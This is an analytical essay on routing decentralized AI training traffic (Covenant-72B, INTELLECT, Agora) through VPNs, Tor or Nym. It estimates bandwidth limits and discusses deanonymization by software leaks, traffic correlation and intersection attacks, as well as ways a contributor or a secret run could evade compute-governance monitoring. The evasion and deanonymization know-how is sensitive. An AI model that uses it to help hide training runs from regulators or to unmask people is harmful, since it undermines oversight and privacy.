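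Peers training INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, had to wait for each other. They trained for about 38 minutes, then exchanged updates for 8.3 minutes on average. They combined the updates with an all-reduce, in which peers pass partial sums among themselves until all have the total. An all-reduce usually runs in a ring, where each of 14 peers sends and receives almost two full copies of the update. At 8 bits per parameter, that is about 19 GB each way, or roughly 300 Mbit/s over the reported time. Because the slowest peer limits the speed of the whole ring, a single peer on Tor could have held up the other 13 for four hours, whereas a late peer in Covenant-72B mostly harmed itself.

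INTELLECT-2's workers had little to upload. Each training step used 4,096 answers, which even at 10,000 tokens each would total only about 160 MB of text across all workers. The obstacle was the 62 GB model, which workers had to download again after each update. Jaghouar and colleagues report that this took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 Mbit/s.

A worker could fall somewhat behind, since in tests on a smaller model, answers from versions up to four steps old did not harm training. But the relay servers kept only the last five versions, and the system typically rejected answers from outdated ones. If a new version appeared every half hour, a worker would have two and a half hours to finish a download, which would require at least 55 Mbit/s. The proxy services' median speed would be enough, although the worker would spend much of its time waiting. At 10 Mbit/s, the servers would delete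 the version long before the download finished.

Pluralis' pipeline needs less bandwidth but is more sensitive to delay. Snewin gives the example of a 7.5-billion-parameter model that passes 67 MB between stages for a single text sequence. At 100 Mbit/s, this takes about five seconds per stage and about three minutes for the whole model. Pluralis compresses the data a hundredfold, so each stage takes 0.05 seconds at 100 Mbit/s or half a second at 10 Mbit/s.

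Compression doesn't shorten the time a packet takes to travel. In a model with seven stages, a batch of text crosses six boundaries going forward and six going back, so an overlay that adds half a second to each crossing would add six seconds to every batch. Peers can work on other batches in the meantime, but a lone peer on a slow path would get little work, because Node0's software sent more work to machines that returned batches quickly.

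Delay is also likely to slow Psyche's Consilience run. Its peers exchange updates after every training step, so a slow path holds them up far more often than it does peers that train alone for 20 minutes between exchanges.

### The load on the overlay itself

Twenty Covenant-72B peers would move nearly 790 GB per round. Spread over 20 minutes, this is 5.2 Gbit/s, or 1.2% of the 426 Gbit/s that Nothing to Hide lists for Tor's exit relays. The true share may be twice that, because Tor's statistics add incoming and outgoing traffic together, according to Nothing to Hide's *Tor relays* page. The number of tokens and the batch size suggest the run took about 5,500 rounds, which would total over 4 petabytes.

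Tor could therefore carry one such run, but 20 users would take up a percent or two of a network that serves millions. If they all exchanged updates in the same 70 seconds, they would need about 90 Gbit/s, a fifth of the listed exit capacity. Tor's developers have long treated heavy use as a problem. *Performance Improvements on Tor* (2009) proposed slowing down overactive connections, and relays now give priority to connections that have carried little data recently. A busy relay would therefore send a training peer's data last.

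Nym carries much less traffic. Cao and Green put it at about 3 billion packets a day, or 6 terabytes at 2 kilobytes per packet. Covenant-72B's peers would transfer that much in under three hours.

VPN companies have more capacity, but a peer that keeps up with Covenant-72B moves about 2.7 terabytes a day, enough to use up a 2-terabyte monthly limit in less than a day.

### Ports, addresses and firewalls

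An overlay that is fast enough may still not work with a training network's software. Agora requires an open port that other peers can reach, according to Pluralis' *Requirements*. A machine without one can join but never processes a batch. INTELLECT-2's workers also had to accept an incoming connection to receive their invitation.

Overlays mostly carry connections that their users open to others. A Tor exit relay does not forward new incoming connections to the user. Tor's onion services can receive them, but only from other Tor users, and Agora's software expects an ordinary IPv4 address. Only some VPNs forward a port to the customer. Nym deliberately has no directory of its users' addresses, so a training network would have to distribute them itself. *Hidden Services Protocol for Mixnets* (2026) presents a prototype for hosting services behind Nym, but the prototype changes how nodes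 process packets, so it had to be tested on a private copy of the mixnet.

Agora's entry tests rule out Tor and Nym's mixnet, even leaving the port aside. Nym's mixing alone takes longer than the 80 milliseconds that Agora allows for a round trip to its North American peers. Tor's software chooses relays by weight, and relays in the EU hold about three-quarters of the total, so a path between two American machines will almost always cross the Atlantic. The median Tor relay also can't carry the 200 Mbit/s that Agora requires. Node0 had looser requirements, and many of its 303 active participants had less than 100 Mbit/s.

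INTELLECT-2's relay servers also limited the traffic they accepted from each IP address, so workers behind the same VPN server or Tor exit would have shared one limit. The servers' firewalls admitted only active workers. They could have accepted a VPN server with a fixed address, but Tor would have been harder to accommodate because a user's exit address changes over time.

Apart from its size, Covenant-72B was the easiest of these networks to combine with an overlay. Its files went through web storage, so its peers opened all their connections themselves. About 85% of Tor's exit relays allow web traffic, but 82% block at least some other ports. Tor also does not support UDP, which iroh uses for direct connections, so Psyche's peers could not simply send those connections through Tor.

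### Workable, slow and impracticable combinations

The verdicts in the table assume the speeds used above and software that the developers have not adapted to overlays.

| Traffic | VPN | Tor | Nym mixnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations and wallet transactions | Workable | Workable | Workable |
| Covenant-72B as its developers ran it | Impracticable at 132 Mbit/s; workable at several Gbit/s | Impracticable | Impracticable |
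| The same model with one recompressed average | Workable | Slow: 52 minutes of transfers per round | Impracticable |
| 8-billion-parameter model with a recompressed average | Workable | Workable with 20-minute training periods | Slow: over an hour per round |
| INTELLECT-1 | Slow, and delays every other peer | Impracticable | Impracticable |
| INTELLECT-2 | Slow, and only with a fixed address and an open port | Impracticable | Impracticable |
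| Pluralis' Agora | Workable with a fast, nearby server and an open port | Impracticable | Impracticable |

I2P is no better than Tor in any of these cases, and it has too few exits to suit networks that use web storage. Nym's two-server mode can be grouped with VPNs for traffic like Covenant-72B's, but it cannot connect two peers to each other.

The first row matters for contributors who think about anonymity only for their wallets. They can register through Tor or Nym without a noticeable slowdown, but if they exchange updates over their ordinary connection, the storage company or the other peers still receive their IP address.

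## How far an overlay hides a contributor who uses one

If an overlay can carry a contributor's traffic, because the model is small or the VPN is fast, the other peers and the storage company see a relay's address instead of the contributor's. The training software can still leak the contributor's address, or an observer can find it by matching the traffic on both sides of the overlay. Researchers have shown both with file sharing, Bitcoin or web browsing. Nobody seems to have tried either on a training run, so the conclusions about training below are inferences from those results.

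### Software that gives the address away

In early 2010, a team in France ran six Tor exit relays for 23 days and looked for the real addresses of the BitTorrent users whose traffic came through them. Manils, Chaabane and colleagues (2010), in *Compromising Tor Anonymity Exploiting P2P Information Leakage*, describe three ways of finding them, none of which involved breaking Tor's encryption:

1. Some BitTorrent programs wrote the user's IP address into their own messages. The team captured about 200,000 tracker requests, and 35% of them had something in the address field. These contained 3,698 different public addresses, which the team did not verify and left out of its totals.
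2. Most users contacted only the tracker through Tor and exchanged files directly, probably for speed. On one exit relay, the researchers inserted a peer of their own into the trackers' replies. Users' programs then connected to this peer, which exposed 2,240 real addresses. About 72% of users were hiding from the tracker alone.
3. BitTorrent's DHT uses UDP, which Tor cannot carry. The most popular program, µTorrent, therefore contacted the DHT over the user's ordinary connection and published the real address there. The researchers saw the user's port number in the traffic through their relays and looked for an address with the same port in the DHT. This exposed 6,151 addresses.

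The third leak caught even people who had told their software to use Tor for everything.

*One Bad Apple Spoils the Bunch* (Le Blond, Manils and colleagues, 2011) covers the same 23 days and puts the total at 10,000 addresses. It also measures how many other connections can be traced once one is. Tor sends several of a user's connections along the same path, so anyone who links one of them to the user can link the rest. For every 100 BitTorrent connections the team traced, it could attribute another 193 to the same users, including visits to websites. In all, the team traced 9% of the connections that passed through its relays.

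*Bitcoin over Tor isn't a good idea* (Biryukov and Pustogarov, 2014) describes an attack on Bitcoin users who connect through Tor. Bitcoin nodes banned an IP address for 24 hours if it sent a malformed message, so an attacker could send such messages through other people's exit relays until Bitcoin's nodes had banned all of those relays. Bitcoin users on Tor could then connect only through the attacker's exit relays or to the attacker's nodes. Biryukov and Pustogarov estimated that the attack would require 1–3% of Tor's exit bandwidth and 1,000 to 1,500 Bitcoin nodes, and would cost less than $2,500 a month. They tested the ban by getting about 7,500 nodes to block a relay of their own.

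They also found a way to recognise a returning user. Bitcoin nodes save the addresses of other nodes and share them on request. An attacker's node could give a user a unique set of fake addresses and look for the same set in later sessions. If the user ever connected without Tor, the set would link the user's real IP address to all the earlier transactions. Of 100 addresses the researchers planted in their own test client, 98 remained after three hours, and 36 remained after eight hours and nine restarts.

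Linking a contributor's sessions in a training network doesn't require planted addresses, because a persistent peer ID or hotkey already links them. Someone could train through a VPN for two months, restart once with the VPN off, and connect their home IP address to the whole history of that peer ID. In a network like Agora, where the operator regularly saves the contents of the DHT, the mistake would stay on record.

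| Flaw | Where researchers found it | Where a training client could share it |
|---|---|---|
| Data that the overlay cannot carry goes out over the ordinary connection | BitTorrent's DHT | Software built on iroh, if the contributor uses Tor |
| The software reports its own address | BitTorrent's tracker requests | Psyche, whose peers exchange addresses; INTELLECT-2, whose workers sent theirs to the operator |
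| Only some of the traffic uses the overlay | BitTorrent users who hid only from trackers | Any network, if a contributor registers through Tor but trains without it |
| An identifier links protected and unprotected sessions | Bitcoin's saved addresses | Any network with lasting peer IDs or hotkeys |
| A ban on one user affects everyone behind the same relay | Bitcoin's 24-hour bans | Any network that blocks or limits peers by IP address |

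A VPN that covers the whole machine avoids the first flaw, because it also carries UDP. It often avoids the second too. In the 2010 experiment, two-thirds of the BitTorrent handshakes that included an IPv4 address contained only the address of a Tor exit relay, probably because the program had used Tor to ask an outside service for its address. But most of the public addresses in the tracker requests were IPv6. Many machines have a public IPv6 address, which a program can read without using an outside service. Peers in iroh send each other their local addresses, which might include a public IPv6 address.

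Altered tracker replies are a smaller worry for training. The attack worked because the replies had no encryption or authentication, whereas iroh's peers check each other's keys and web storage normally uses encrypted connections.

Even mature software has leaks of this kind. Bitcoin's main program used to rely on Tor and I2P peers to report its own address, which leaked private information. Bitcoin Optech's *Anonymity networks* lists a 2026 fix that makes the program ignore those reports. Training clients are much younger, and their developers did not design them for overlays. Bitcoin Optech also warns that anonymity networks make it easy to create many false identities. A training network that pays for work therefore has a reason to refuse peers that connect through Tor.

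### Matching the traffic on both sides

Even flawless software leaves the timing of the traffic visible. Tor forwards data as fast as it can, so a burst that leaves a contributor's home comes out of the exit relay moments later with much the same pattern of timing and volume. Traffic correlation uses this pattern to match the traffic at both ends without reading its contents.

The observer needs to see traffic on both sides of the overlay. The contributor's internet provider, the entry relay or a network between them could observe the contributor's side. The exit relay, the destination or a network between them could observe the far side. Some large networks carry traffic on both sides. *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* (2026) found that the carrier Hurricane Electric stood out as such a network for IPv6 traffic from the United States, and that the risk of one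 network seeing both sides was lower for users in Russia.

A training run can reveal when a contributor's traffic arrives on the far side of an overlay. Every participant in Covenant-72B knew where the others stored their updates, and online storage normally records when each file arrived. A participant who could read those times would only have needed to observe the contributor's side to match the two. The company that runs an ordinary VPN can see both sides, so it doesn't need to match anything.

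The risk grows with time. In *Users Get Routed* (2013), Johnson, Wacek and colleagues simulated how long Tor users could go before one observer saw both sides of a path they used. An observer with a moderate number of relays would do so for 80% of users within six months. A single well-placed network could do so for nearly everyone in some locations within three months. The study assumed that an observer who could see both sides would succeed in matching the traffic.

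At the time, a Tor user had three entry relays and replaced them every month or two. Tor has since moved to fewer entry relays that stay in use longer, which matters a lot for a run of 80 days. If an observer holds 1% of the entry capacity, a contributor who keeps one entry relay throughout has a 1% chance of picking one of the observer's. With a new entry relay every ten days, the chance is

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 7.7%

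For the unlucky 1%, however, a longer run is worse. Covenant-72B lasted about 5,500 rounds, so if each upload took a new path and the observer also held 1% of the exit capacity, the observer would see both ends of the path about 55 times.

### How well matching works

DeepCorr, published by Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr in 2018, changed researchers' view of how much data is needed to match connections on the two sides of an overlay. Its neural network was right 96% of the time using about 900 packets from each connection, compared with 4% for an earlier method on the same data. But it had to compare every connection on one side with every connection on the other, which is very slow when there are many connections.

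The newest method, *InstantCoFFEA* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026), removes most of that work. It splits each connection into 11 overlapping time windows and turns each window into a list of numbers, so that the two sides of one connection get similar lists. For each window, it then looks up only the 32 most similar candidates and records how often each candidate appears and how high it ranks. With about 200,000 connections on each side, this matching step took 39 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 573 seconds for its predecessor, DeepCoFFEA.

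In the usual laboratory test, where every connection has a partner on the other side, the method scored 0.96. The score combines precision (the share of claimed matches that are right) with recall (the share of true matches found), and its maximum is 1. Real observers have a harder task because most connections they see on one side have no partner on the other. Hong and colleagues simulated an observer whose relays had about 1% of Tor's bandwidth. In ten minutes, the observer saw 13,889 connections going into Tor and 36,300 coming out. Of the roughly 504 million possible pairs, 352 were real, or one in 1.4 million. Under these conditions, the method's score fell to 0.53 and DeepCoFFEA's fell to 0.42.

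Because real pairs are so rare, even a very accurate method can report more false pairs than real ones. Suppose a method finds all 352 real pairs and wrongly accepts only one in a million of the others. It would also report about 504 false pairs, so only 41% of its matches would be right. The researchers conclude that the low base rate has replaced computing time as the main obstacle to matching on a large scale.

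The base rate had a similar effect in the tests in *RECTor* (Wu, Divakaran and colleagues, 2025). They used 500 connections on each side, of which 50 had a partner, and found 70% of the real matches at a false-positive rate of 20%. If that rate applies once to each of the 450 connections without a partner, the observer gets 35 real matches and 90 false ones. If it applies to every possible pair, there are about 50,000 false matches. The method is good for shortening a list of suspects, but a single match would be very weak evidence against anyone.

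How much an observer sees depends heavily on who it is. In the simulation by Hong and colleagues, the observer with 1% of the bandwidth could observe both sides of only 0.024% of paths. The best-placed network, AS174, could observe both sides of 2.9%, and the Amsterdam internet exchange 12.9%. A few large carriers, or a government that can compel them, are therefore a greater threat to a contributor than someone who rents a few relays.

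All of these tests used visits to web pages. A Covenant-72B upload fills over a million packets, so an observer would have far more to compare than the 900 packets DeepCorr used. However, Hong and colleagues did not model Conflux, which could make matching harder for an observer who sees only one of a connection's two paths.

### The German cases

In September 2024, the German broadcaster NDR reported that police had used timing analysis against Tor users while investigating Boystown, a site for sharing images of child abuse. According to NDR, police monitored Tor relays, in some cases for months, and repeatedly identified entry relays that one of the site's operators was using. A court in Frankfurt then ordered the internet provider Telefónica to identify the customers connecting to one of those relays. An expert from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had seen some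 of the documents and said they strongly suggested that such attacks had succeeded several times over a period of years.

The Tor Project replied that nobody had shown it the documents. From what it knew, it believed that police had identified one user of an outdated version of Ricochet, a chat program. This version lacked Vanguards, a protection against attempts to discover a user's entry relay. The project said that the attacks dated from 2019 to 2021 and that newer versions included Vanguards.

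The reply narrows the claim but does not refute it. The case also shows how investigators can avoid the base-rate problem. Once they knew the entry relay, they only had to identify which of one provider's customers were using it at the right times, rather than search millions of pairs of connections.

Each Ricochet user's machine also ran an onion service, so anyone who knew its address could send it a message and would know when data should arrive there. It is not public whether the police did this. A training client might accept work through an onion service, and whoever sent the work would then know when data should arrive at the contributor's machine.

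### What regular rounds add

Training differs from web browsing in that the same pattern repeats for weeks. Suppose an internet provider, or a state with access to its records, is looking for the contributor behind a certain Covenant-72B peer. It has a million candidate connections and knows when the peer uploaded each update. As an illustration, assume that an unrelated connection has a 1% chance of showing a suitable burst at the right moment. If rounds are independent, the expected number of unrelated connections that match every time falls quickly:

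| Rounds observed | Expected false matches |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.01 |

Four rounds took less than an hour and a half. By this calculation, a low base rate would hardly protect a contributor in a run of 80 days.

The rounds are not independent, though, because whatever made a connection match once may still apply 20 minutes later. Suppose 1,000 of the million connections carry heavy traffic all day, and each has a 90% chance of matching in any round. After four rounds, about 656 of them are still on the list. The observer needs 66 rounds, or almost a day, to get the expected number below one. This is much longer than an hour and a half, but only a small part of the run.

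Other peers in the same run are a more lasting problem for the observer. In Covenant-72B, an average of 24.4 peers submitted updates each round, all on the protocol's schedule. If the observer can time bursts only to within a minute or so, any other peers among the candidates will match every time, and watching for longer will not rule them out. Regular bursts can therefore show that a connection belongs to a peer in the run, but not which one.

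A government that wants to stop a run may need to know only which houses are taking part, not which peer ID belongs to each. But connecting a person to the rewards of a particular account requires telling the peers apart.

### Telling peers apart by their absences

Peers that share a schedule still go offline at different times, for example when one loses power or another's owner stops it to install an update. An observer who knows which rounds each peer missed can compare these gaps with the quiet periods on each connection. This is a form of intersection attack, in which the observer lists the users who were online each time an anonymous account was active and keeps only those who appear on every list.

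Suppose there are 24 peers, and each misses 2% of rounds independently of the others. In any given round, the chance that exactly one of two particular peers is absent is

2 × 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 3.9%

The chance that 100 rounds pass without separating the two is about 0.018. After 100 rounds, or about 35 hours, a connection that belongs to one peer would also fit an average of 0.4 of the other 23 peers. After 200 rounds, it would fit an average of fewer than 0.01 of them.

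The result depends on having a good record of when peers were absent. In Covenant-72B, the validator announced to the whole network which peers' updates it had selected in each round. This is a poor record of absences because it leaves out peers that were active but whose updates were not selected. The files in each peer's storage bucket would be a better record, if the peer had not deleted them. In a Pluralis run, the public dashboard could be better still, and would also give the observer a username.

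Errors in the record can also mislead an observer. A peer whose upload arrives late may look absent even though its connection was busy, so an observer who rules out a candidate after one mismatch could rule out the right one. An outage at the storage company interrupts every peer at once, so it doesn't help tell them apart. Two peers in the same data centre may also be hard to distinguish, because they may go down together every time.

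Join and leave dates may distinguish peers even without a detailed record. At least 70 peers took part in Covenant-72B, but only about 24 were active at once, so many must have joined or left during the run. If a connection's bursts start on the day a hotkey registered and stop on the day that hotkey became inactive, few other peers are likely to match those dates.

### Whether training traffic can pass for something else

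Some writers on AI governance think training traffic is easy to disguise. Kryś and colleagues think developers could probably mask their communication patterns. They point out that INTELLECT-1's machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and that developers could delay an exchange by several training steps to make the timing less regular. Ansari lists this among the challenges for compute governance but relies on their paper, so it is not independent evidence.

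Neither paper measured this, and nobody seems to have published a test of whether training connections can be told apart from ordinary traffic. The claim is plausible for an observer who sees one connection briefly and doesn't know that a run exists. INTELLECT-1's machines each sent about 19 GB per exchange, which could look much like a company's backups.

An irregular exchange schedule gives much weaker protection against an observer who already knows about the run and has a record of the uploads. INTELLECT-1's peers took 100 training steps in 38 minutes, or about 23 seconds per step, so postponing the exchange by five steps would move it by about two minutes. The burst would leave the contributor's connection and reach the other peers with the same delay, so the timing at both ends would still match. An irregular schedule could even help the observer, because an unrelated connection whose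 traffic happens to repeat every 46 minutes would no longer match.

The dispute is therefore partly about two different tasks, hiding a run and hiding a contributor. This kind of disguise may keep a secret run from standing out in a cloud company's traffic. It does little for a contributor to a public run, where anyone may be able to look up when each peer was active. Protecting that contributor requires changing the timing between the two sides of the overlay.

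### Padding and delay

Overlays can hide a contributor by adding decoy traffic (padding) or by delaying data. *Anonymity Trilemma* (Das, Meiser and colleagues, 2018) proved that no system can combine strong anonymity with short delays and little extra traffic against an observer who can watch the whole network. For strong anonymity, the number of time steps a message may wait, multiplied by the number of decoys each user sends per step, cannot fall far below one. If messages wait at most ten steps, for example, each user has to send a decoy every ten or twenty steps.

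In Covenant-72B's training run, for example, each round lasted about 1,270 seconds, and the exchange of updates took 70 of them. A peer could hide its bursts by sending and receiving at that rate all the time, but it would then transfer about 18 times as much data, or roughly 700 GB per round instead of 39. Alternatively, the network could spread each exchange over the whole next round. This would add no data, but every peer would train on a model that lacked the latest updates, which might slow learning.

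Padding also has to continue when the peer is not training. A constant stream hides the training rounds, but if it stops whenever the machine crashes, it reveals the absences that an observer needs for an intersection attack. A separate device could keep the stream going during a crash, but not during a power cut.

Even if an overlay hides the rhythm of a contributor's traffic, an observer can still see its volume. Few people send and receive hundreds of megabits per second through an overlay all day. If only the peers in one run do so, a contributor's anonymity set is about 24, even though millions of people use the same overlay. A peer that trains a model small enough for Nym's default rate would instead send the same steady stream of packets as other Nym users, so its anonymity set would include them.

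### What no overlay touches

An overlay changes only the address and perhaps the timing that others see. A contributor who sells rewards through an exchange account leaves the same payment trail whether or not they use an overlay. Such a trail can be easy to follow. *Deanonymizing Tor hidden service users through Bitcoin transactions analysis* (2018) collected Bitcoin addresses that people had posted on Twitter and the forum BitcoinTalk, and searched the blockchain for payments from them to sites that operate inside Tor. It linked many users to sites such as WikiLeaks, Silk Road and The Pirate Bay, and some users' public profiles revealed who they were. Tor had hidden their connections, but their payments are still public on the blockchain.

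A contributor's login, such as a Hugging Face account in Agora or an email address in RL Swarm, also stays the same whatever IP address they connect from. If the contributor has ever used that account or mailbox from home without the overlay, the company that provides it may have logged their home IP address, even if they always train through the overlay. If a network required a device certificate, that would also stay the same however many relays the contributor used.

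When a contributor rents a machine, the training traffic shows only the cloud company's address, even without an overlay. Hiding that address makes it harder to find out which company to ask, but the company still has its customer records. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) discusses proposals for cloud companies to keep records and verify customers on behalf of regulators, which would make those records more complete. A contributor who wanted to stay anonymous would have to protect the rental account as carefully as the training traffic, starting with the first visit to the company's website.
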